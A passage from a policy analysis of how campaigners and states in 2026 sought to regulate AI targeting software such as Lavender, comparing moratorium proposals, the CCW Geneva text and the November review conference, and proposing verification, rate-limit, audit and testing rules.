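At a February 2026 summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain, Stop Killer Robots (2026) told governments that unenforceable guidelines were not enough and that military AI must come under "the same legal scrutiny" as autonomous weapons. Elizabeth Minor, the campaign's head of policy, said that any weapon or military tool that "reduces a person to a data point for killing" was unacceptable.

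Campaigners made more specific demands in June, when the UN held its first meeting devoted to military AI as a whole. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, described the meeting as an informal exchange. The Stop Killer Robots Youth Network (2026) argued there that automation bias and time pressure undermine accountability even where human oversight is "nominally present". The main proposal was a moratorium, which Human Rights Watch put forward in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for the meeting. Human Rights Watch helped to found Stop Killer Robots and coordinated it until 2021. It wrote that it was joining the campaign in its call for action, so the moratorium was the campaign's position as well as its own.

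In a briefing, Human Rights Watch asked states to immediately suspend the use of all AI, including generative AI, "as the basis for targeting decisions". It also asked them to disclose immediately what part AI plays in their use of force and how this affects civilians. The briefing focuses on AI that supports decisions on the use of force, including estimates of civilian harm. It leaves out autonomous weapons, for which Human Rights Watch wants a separate treaty.

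The moratorium would stay in place until states had taken steps to:

- keep data out of these systems if someone gathered it in breach of human rights or other international law, or if it is unreliable or otherwise inappropriate;
- ensure meaningful human control of every system used in military operations, with a speed and scale that users can cope with mentally;
- ensure that life-and-death decisions are not "de facto automated" and that people always deliberate and have the information they need;
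- require systems to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable, and be open about their uses and effects.

These conditions address several of the failures described in Gaza and Iran. The rule on unreliable data would apply to the old record behind the Minab strike, which the pipeline of harm does not explain. The requirement that users be able to cope with the speed and scale would in effect limit how long a target list could be.

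But the conditions include no numbers, and the recommendations do not specify who would decide when a state had met them. An army could declare that its officers deliberate before every strike, and outsiders could not check. Figures on how often officers reject nominated targets would make the condition on de facto automation testable, but the briefing's recommendations include no request for them.

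#### How the demands differ

Other groups in the coalition used different wording. Article 36's *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, written in 2026 by Richard Moyes with Albane Guyot, asks states to address AI-led targeting specifically instead of treating it as one item under military AI. The group wants a halt until international rules are in place. It says those rules should stop AI from serving as the "primary basis" for life-and-death decisions and let people refuse to have their data used in military systems. It also wants the rules to make states disclose which targeting functions they use and any harm that results.

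On 16 June a large group of organisations made an even broader demand in Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026). CADE's *Rights groups call for halt to AI use in military* lists Stop Killer Robots among the signatories. The organisations denied that a "human in the loop" or technical safeguards could make such systems acceptable at present. They also called on technology companies to refuse contracts with armed forces that may be violating international law, and on states to stop exporting AI decision-support systems for targeting people.

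| Who | What armies should stop | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch, with Stop Killer Robots | Using AI "as the basis for targeting decisions" | Until states have taken the steps listed above |
| Article 36 | Using AI-driven systems "as a basis for target recommendations" | Until the necessary international rules exist |
| Joint statement | Using AI tools "in the conduct of military targeting" | No end point for this demand |

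The differences matter because armies would read the wording as closely as they read the definition of an autonomous weapon. The Israeli military already says that neither the Gospel nor Lavender may be the sole basis for choosing a target, so it could claim to comply with a ban on using AI as "the basis" if that phrase means the only or main one. Article 36's halt is harder to avoid because it applies earlier, when a program produces the recommendation. The joint statement is the hardest to avoid, but it would probably also stop an army from using AI to check whether a site on its list had become a school.

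None of the three demands makes an exception for a country under invasion, and Ukraine could reasonably object to this. The joint statement's wording would clearly cover Avengers. Human Rights Watch's wording might not, because it is debatable whether Avengers is "the basis" of a decision when a person checks the video. The groups could address the objection by applying their demands first to software that infers from indirect evidence who belongs to an armed group. Human Rights Watch comes close to this when it asks states to deal first with the uses of greatest humanitarian concern and notes that different uses need different responses.

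#### An argument from existing law

Human Rights Watch also made a legal argument that does not depend on a moratorium or a new treaty. Attackers must take all feasible precautions, and what is feasible depends partly on how much time they have. Commanders who choose software that shortens the time for verifying a target create that shortage themselves, and the group argues that an army should not be able to "manufacture the very time pressure" that it then gives as its reason for skipping precautions.

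This argument is a good answer to an officer who says there was no time to study each name on a long list. It is weaker when the enemy forces a quick decision, as when a howitzer is about to fire. Some cases will fall in between, because an army may adopt fast software to keep up with an opponent who already has it. Even so, the argument could apply to today's strikes, while a treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and only after it entered into force.

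### The case for and against a wider treaty

Campaigners could press for a single treaty on both autonomous weapons and targeting software. The most obvious reason is that the reported harm from targeting software is already very large. In its March 2025 answers, Stop Killer Robots wrote that there were no verified reports yet of weapons choosing and attacking targets without human approval, but that target-recommendation systems were already in use. Reports of autonomous attacks in Ukraine have since accumulated, but nobody has linked them to civilian deaths on the scale of those in Gaza.

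Campaigners object to autonomous weapons because no person judges the particular target. The same objection applies to targeting software if an officer approves a name without seeing the evidence, since no person has judged that target either. It would be odd to require meaningful human control when a machine fires but not when it draws up the list of targets.

A narrow treaty might even encourage nominal human approval. If it banned drones that select and attack people, an army could avoid the ban by having an officer press a button for each target, however little the officer knew. Stop Killer Robots admits that it is difficult to verify how much autonomy a weapon has over each function, so inspectors might struggle to tell banned drones from permitted ones.

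The main argument for a narrow treaty is the support it has from states. By August 2026, 130 countries had expressed support for a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, and more than 70 were ready to negotiate from the Geneva draft, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026). Some of them want targeting software for their own forces. Germany, for instance, was one of 42 states that said in September 2025 that they were ready to move towards negotiations, and it is now adopting Ukraine's Delta. A wider treaty might restrict Delta, depending on its wording, which would give the German government a reason to hesitate.

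There is little direct evidence of how many states would leave. The closest thing to a test came in 2024, when the Geneva draft briefly included a clause on supporting systems, but the clause's removal does not show how many governments objected.

The scope of a wider treaty would also be harder to define. Campaigners against landmines sought to ban an object that armies could count and destroy, whereas a targeting program may share a server with maps, supply records and weather forecasts. The same database can help an analyst remove a hospital from a target list or add a home to it. A treaty covering every program that helps to choose a target would include software as simple as Kropyva, and limiting it to AI would lead armies to argue about what counts as AI. Human Rights Watch itself warns that treating AI as a single "weapon" to be defined and regulated in isolation misunderstands the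 technology.

The remaining argument for a narrow treaty, that it would come sooner, now looks weaker. Stanciuc (2026), in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, reported that Russia blocked a mandate to negotiate at the review conference in November 2026 and that the talks will continue until 2028. Keeping targeting software out of the draft helped to build a large majority for a treaty, but it did not win over Russia, which opposed negotiations altogether. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted the states that had spoken in favour of a treaty by the conference's halfway point. If those states negotiate elsewhere, in a forum that does not require consensus, their majority will matter more than Russia's objection.

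The campaign is probably right to keep the two subjects in separate instruments. Adding targeting software to the draft now would risk losing its majority, and rules for a list of names must cover things that rules for a weapon do not, such as the threshold for a rating and the evidence that an officer sees. But separate instruments are a good solution only if campaigners work seriously for both, and the instrument on targeting software is far behind.

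### What the critics still get right

Stop Killer Robots repeatedly addressed AI targeting, and critics who say it ignored the subject are wrong. It commented publicly on Lavender, raised the reports in Geneva within five months, widened its mandate the following year and backed a moratorium in 2026. In 2024 it also gave the subject more attention than the Center for AI Safety or the Future of Life Institute did, and unlike them it eventually asked armies to stop using AI targeting.

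The critics have a stronger case about the treaty. The campaign wants it to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or cannot be used with meaningful human control, and to regulate the rest. Stop Killer Robots would ban anti-personnel systems "even when used with human control", on the grounds that processing people through sensors treats them as objects. The Geneva draft contains no such ban. But even the campaign's proposal would apply only to weapons that attack without a person approving the target.

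The table compares this treaty with the moratorium as Human Rights Watch worded it.

| System | Campaign's proposed treaty | Moratorium of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A drone that finds and attacks soldiers by itself | Prohibited | Left to the treaty |
| Harpy, which attacks radars by itself | Regulated, if people can keep meaningful control | Left to the treaty |
| Lavender, as Abraham's sources described its use | Not covered | Covered |
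| Maven, when officers base a strike on its suggestion | Not covered | Covered |
| Avengers, when a person checks the video | Not covered | Debatable |
| Kropyva, if it contains no AI | Not covered | Not covered |

Together, the two proposals would cover much more than the critics acknowledge. But the treaty is much further along than the moratorium, with a draft text, the support of a majority of states and more than a decade of diplomacy behind it. The moratorium is a demand by campaigners, and the armies that rely most on such software have little incentive to accept it.

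The campaign's August 2026 brief, published two months after the call for a moratorium, opens by noting that reports have linked military AI to serious harm to civilians in Iran and Gaza, but all its recommendations concern autonomous weapons. In November, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) likewise urged states to act on autonomous weapons at the review conference. This focus is understandable, since the conference had to decide on autonomous weapons, and the brief distinguishes them from "military AI more broadly". Even so, campaigners were using deaths in Gaza and Iran to argue for a treaty that would not have applied to the software involved. They could have acknowledged this in the brief, as they had in their list of frequently asked questions.

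A treaty might still affect targeting software indirectly. The campaign expects states will need to extend many of the rules on human control, "with adaptations", to other tools. If negotiators agreed that meaningful control requires a person to have enough time and evidence to judge each target, lawyers could ask why an officer approving names from a list should need less. States could reply that the treaty covers weapons and not the software used to choose targets.

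## What states have decided, 2024 to November 2026

By November 2026 governments had addressed military AI in four settings without adopting a binding rule on targeting software. Three of these efforts cover military AI in general. The fourth, the Geneva talks under the CCW, could still lead to a treaty, but those talks are about autonomous weapons.

### Agreements on military AI in general

The US State Department published a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in November 2023. States that support it make a political commitment that is not legally binding. A separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) produced a non-binding "Blueprint for action" in September 2024. Another summit followed in A Coruña in February 2026.

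In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, on AI in the military domain. In spring 2025 the Secretary-General collected opinions on the subject. The ICRC sent a submission, and a group of researchers including Ingvild Bode sent one specifically about decision support. In June 2026 states held the informal exchange at which Human Rights Watch proposed its moratorium. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, and an informal exchange cannot adopt rules.

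All three efforts cover decision support, but none contains a specific rule for it. In June 2025 Blanchard and Bruun found no multilateral forum dedicated to regulating it. They cite the resolution and the blueprint to show that states agree that the use of military AI must comply with international law and that people remain responsible. Neither requirement would have changed much in Gaza, because the Israeli military says it already meets both.

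### Three options for decision support

Blanchard and Bruun described three ways in which states could deal with decision-support systems.

States could add AI decision-support systems to the talks on autonomous weapons. Diplomats there have spent a decade on how people work with automated systems, and they could use that knowledge immediately. But the Geneva group avoids singling out any technology, so it might neglect problems specific to AI, such as how an army collects the data. It would also miss what regulators have learned about AI in healthcare and policing. Armies use decision support for supplies and conflict forecasting as well as for targeting, so the group would have to pick out the few programs that most resemble autonomous weapons or discuss everything, probably superficially.

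A second option is a dedicated process, perhaps within the General Assembly or REAIM, or as a working group beside the Geneva talks. It could cover subjects those talks have mostly left aside, including surveillance and human rights law. Governments would need time, money and new expertise, and would first have to agree on what to discuss. Two sets of rules might also contradict each other, because a system such as the Patriot could fall under both.

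Finally, states could make no specific rule and rely on general principles for military AI. This approach is flexible and requires few resources, but the principles would probably stay too general to prevent particular harms.

Blanchard and Bruun thought each of the three options was defensible, though their first recommendation was to consider a dedicated process. So far, states have in effect chosen the last of the three. The risk of contradictory rules is a weak reason to stick with that choice, since it arises only once somebody has written rules for targeting software.

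### Legal review and human judgement

The ICRC's approach would apply some existing law without waiting for a new process. Lawyers disagree about whether Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, on the review of new weapons, means and methods of warfare, covers software that only recommends targets. According to Blanchard and Bruun, the ICRC argues that decision support is a means of warfare if it is built into a weapon platform, and a method if it influences how forces use weapons. Under this reading, Lavender would need a review as a method of warfare, because its ratings reportedly affected whom the air force bombed.

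This review takes place before an army adopts the software. Reviewers could ask how often the program is wrong and whether its users can tell. The review would not cover a later decision by commanders to lower the threshold on a day when targets ran short, unless the approval set conditions on use. Neither Israel nor the United States has ratified the treaty that requires the review.

In a December 2025 position paper on autonomous weapons, the ICRC wrote that the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions presuppose a human judgement about the particular context. The same rules apply to an officer with a list of names. If the ICRC is right, an officer who accepts a rating without looking at the case has not made the judgement those rules presuppose, whatever the approval is called.

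### The Geneva text of September 2026

In 2023 the members of the CCW asked their expert group to draw up "elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons by consensus, without deciding whether that instrument would be binding. The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its report on 4 September 2026. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the agreement as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

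The report defines a lethal autonomous weapon much as the June draft does, judging from a Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026). The definition excludes cases in which the people planning or carrying out the attack determine the specific target and the timing.

A few hours before the adoption, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained for the record how the group understood this wording. According to a machine-generated United Nations transcript, he clarified two points that matter for targeting software.

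The definition depends on what a system can do. The group considered proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function but did not adopt them. A Patriot battery that can fire by itself therefore seems to meet the basic description even while its crew keeps it in manual mode, although the exception for specific targets chosen by people may then apply. This reading does not affect Lavender, which could not fire in any mode.

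The other concerns groups of targets. The exception applies if staff have themselves identified a particular enemy formation, because they have then determined a specific group. It does not apply if they name only a class of targets, such as "tanks", and the system works out which objects belong to it, so an order of that kind does not take the weapon outside the definition.

That second situation closely resembles the reported use of Lavender. Commanders decided that junior members of Hamas's military wing were targets, and the program identified them. If an army connected such a program to drones that attacked everyone on its list, the definition would cover the combination, even if the commander claimed to have chosen the group. In Gaza, however, officers approved the names and air crews dropped the bombs, so the September text does not cover Lavender as Abraham's sources described it.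 Nor does it cover the Gospel or Maven.

If an officer approved each name before the drones took off, the answer would be less clear. The chair spoke of targets that personnel "have themselves determined", which suggests more than passive agreement, but he was explaining what a group is. Governments also added their own interpretations of the report. Turkey stated that its references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards" and do not require constant human control of a weapon.

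#### What the group removed

The report contains safeguards that would be useful if they applied to target lists. 日本時事新聞 lists measures against biased data and automation bias, limits on the types of target and on the duration and area of an operation, and a responsible human chain of command. Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or in a stronger form, and in particular to keep the paragraph on the role of people.

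States nevertheless weakened the text. On 3 September, the chair removed a paragraph instructing them not to make or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law. The chair did so because some delegations would not accept "shall" and the milder "should" might have weakened existing duties, according to the transcript in United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Switzerland called the revised draft a minimum basis for going forward. Austria later complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute.

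An earlier draft would also have limited autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. That limit was gone by July, and the ICRC tried and failed to have it restored.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The 128 parties to the CCW met in Geneva from 16 November until the early hours of 21 November to decide what the expert group should do next. By September, 76 states had said that the group's text was a good enough basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Seventy of them were parties to the convention, which is a majority of its parties, but its decisions require consensus.

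日本時事新聞 compared the competing proposals with the outcome:

| Proposal or decision | What the group would write | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol, binding on states that join | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference paper | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
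| Decision adopted | An instrument whose legal nature is open | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

Under the decision, the group will draft by consensus an instrument that sets out how international humanitarian law applies to lethal autonomous weapons and how states should carry it out. The group will also consider whether the law needs further development and recommend whether states should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol. The mandate does not include the word "negotiate". The group's first two meetings will be from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027.

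The decision goes a little further than the 2023 mandate, because the group will now write the instrument itself. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had presided, welcomed a "significant step forward", while Stop Killer Robots called the result the lowest common denominator. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The decision changes nothing for targeting software before 2028, since the mandate covers only autonomous weapons and any state can block a proposal to widen it.

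#### Who wanted what

The United States argued that a non-binding document would be easier to update as technology changes and that states could apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians when armies use them properly.

Russia took a similar view of the law. At a preparatory meeting in September, its delegate saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion and each state to decide for itself how people should control such weapons. In a report on the conference, Stanciuc blamed Russia for blocking negotiations. The Swiss account that Ziegler reproduces lists the United States among the opponents. According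 to 日本時事新聞, the final document does not identify any opponents. The stated positions of Russia and the United States were both incompatible with a mandate for a binding treaty.

European governments were divided. Austria, Belgium and Ireland asked for a protocol within a year, and Austria warned that another round of deliberation would settle nothing. France accepted the September text but stressed that it was not a treaty. The United Kingdom wanted a mandate that could "command broad support". Turkey opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument.

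Peru had a different role, because its ambassador in Geneva chaired the committee responsible for autonomous weapons. In September he called the agreed report a solid foundation for future work and promised to consult all sides. He was speaking as a chairman seeking agreement, and did not argue for or against a treaty.

The General Assembly decides by majority, so it offers a way round the consensus rule. On 29 October 2026 its disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a draft resolution calling on CCW members to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. A treaty backed by such a majority might come sooner, but it would not bind states that stayed out. These could include the United States and Israel, whose armies' targeting software has been among the most criticised. A wider treaty that covered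 Maven and the Gospel would face the same problem.

### Rules that could reach a target list

Diplomats and campaigners have drafted several rules that could limit targeting software, mostly with autonomous weapons in mind. The table gives the closest proposal for each of five rules and shows whether that proposal, as written, would apply to Lavender. "Geneva draft" means the December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). The group later changed its details.

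| Rule | Closest proposal | Applies to Lavender? | How to check compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum verification | Human Rights Watch: people always deliberate, with the information they need | Yes | Have other analysts repeat a sample of approvals |
| Limit on the rate of nominations | Human Rights Watch: a speed and scale that users can cope with; Geneva draft: a limit on autonomous engagements | Only the first | Compare approvals with staff hours |
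| Records of each approval | Blanchard and Bruun: audit trails for both kinds of system | Yes | Inspect the logs |
| Testing | Geneva draft: realistic simulations before deployment | No | Review the results, then test again in use |
| No targeting of people by profile | ICRC and Article 36: a ban for autonomous weapons | No | Examine the inputs and training data |

#### Minimum verification

Attackers already have a duty to verify targets, but no treaty specifies the minimum an officer must do. National military manuals give some guidance. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* notes that Norway's manual requires attackers to locate "the right person" in a planned attack, and that the American manual requires them to confirm that the object under attack is the intended target.

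The same article, from a law-of-war institute at the US military academy, supports an argument for starting with target lists, because an attacker can complete verification before launch only if a person has already selected the target. A strict minimum is therefore easier to demand of an officer with a list of names, who is often not under fire. The rule could require the officer to read the evidence behind each rating and consult at least one source the program has not used.

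An army could measure the effect by having a second team review a random sample of the same cases without knowing the first team's decisions. It could also plant fictitious names with weak evidence and count how many the reviewers reject, as long as it removes any they approve before anyone plans a strike. Either method would produce a detection rate, which nobody has published.

#### A limit on the rate

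The Geneva draft asked states to limit "the number of engagements" that a weapon can undertake on its own. A corresponding rule for software would limit how many nominations each reviewer may approve. If n reviewers work h hours a day and each check takes t minutes, the most they can approve in a day is

n × h × 60 ÷ t.

With 20 reviewers working ten hours, a check of half an hour allows 400 approvals a day.

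Israel struck an average of 429 targets a day in the first five weeks of the war. At that rate, 22 reviewers could have spent half an hour on each target. The Israeli military had hundreds of people in its target directorate, so a limit per reviewer would not necessarily have slowed the bombing, but it would have prevented officers from approving tens of thousands of names in a few days. A limit on the total number of targets would restrain an army more, but governments at war would be unlikely to accept one.

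The limit per reviewer is easy to check against duty rosters, but a reviewer can meet it just by leaving a file open for half an hour without reading it. The limit therefore works only together with a test of what reviewers catch.

#### Records and testing

Blanchard and Bruun consider audit trails relevant to decision support as well as to autonomous weapons. A useful record for a system like Lavender would show the rating, the threshold, the approver's name, what evidence the officer opened and how long the decision took. An investigator could then tell whether the officer had been careless or a commander had set an impossible pace. The Geneva draft provided only for "internal mechanisms" to investigate incidents, so the army would be investigating itself. Parliamentary or judicial inspectors with security clearance could read the logs without publishing them.

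Testing has the widest support of the five, at least for weapons. The Geneva draft called for realistic simulations and steps against automation bias. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) emphasized tests in variable conditions, and Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) called for making the draft's requirements legal obligations. Tests of targeting software have to include the human reviewers, because a program and a person who work well separately may do badly together. They should also measure errors near the threshold, which an average for the whole list hides.

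#### People as profiles

The group Article 36 argued in *Targeting people* (2019) for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. In *Target profiles* (2020), it proposed regulating the contents of a weapon's target profile, which is its stored description of a target. In an August 2026 working paper, the ICRC offered treaty language that would prohibit weapons whose target profile "represents one or more persons". The ICRC doubts that such weapons could reliably spare fighters who are wounded or surrendering, and fears that police forces and criminals would acquire them.

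Lavender reportedly had a profile of a person, built from patterns in surveillance data, but it did not apply force, so this language would not cover it. States would need to prohibit armies from nominating people as targets on such a profile alone, or to require direct evidence of what the person does in the armed group, since an army could get around the first rule by adding a token second source.

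The ICRC has also proposed restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. If states extended that rule to software that nominates buildings as targets, the Gospel could still propose a rocket launcher but not a private home. A house is never military by nature and becomes a target only through its use, location or purpose. That status can change within hours, as in the ICRC's example of a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers. The rule would not have protected the school in Minab, because the old record listed it as part of a naval base.

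Checking a rule on profiles would require access to a program's inputs and training data, and governments will resist that. In September, Turkey stated for the record that nothing in the Geneva report should oblige a state to share source code or training data. Reporting how many nominations reviewers refused and how many errors a second team found would not disclose either.
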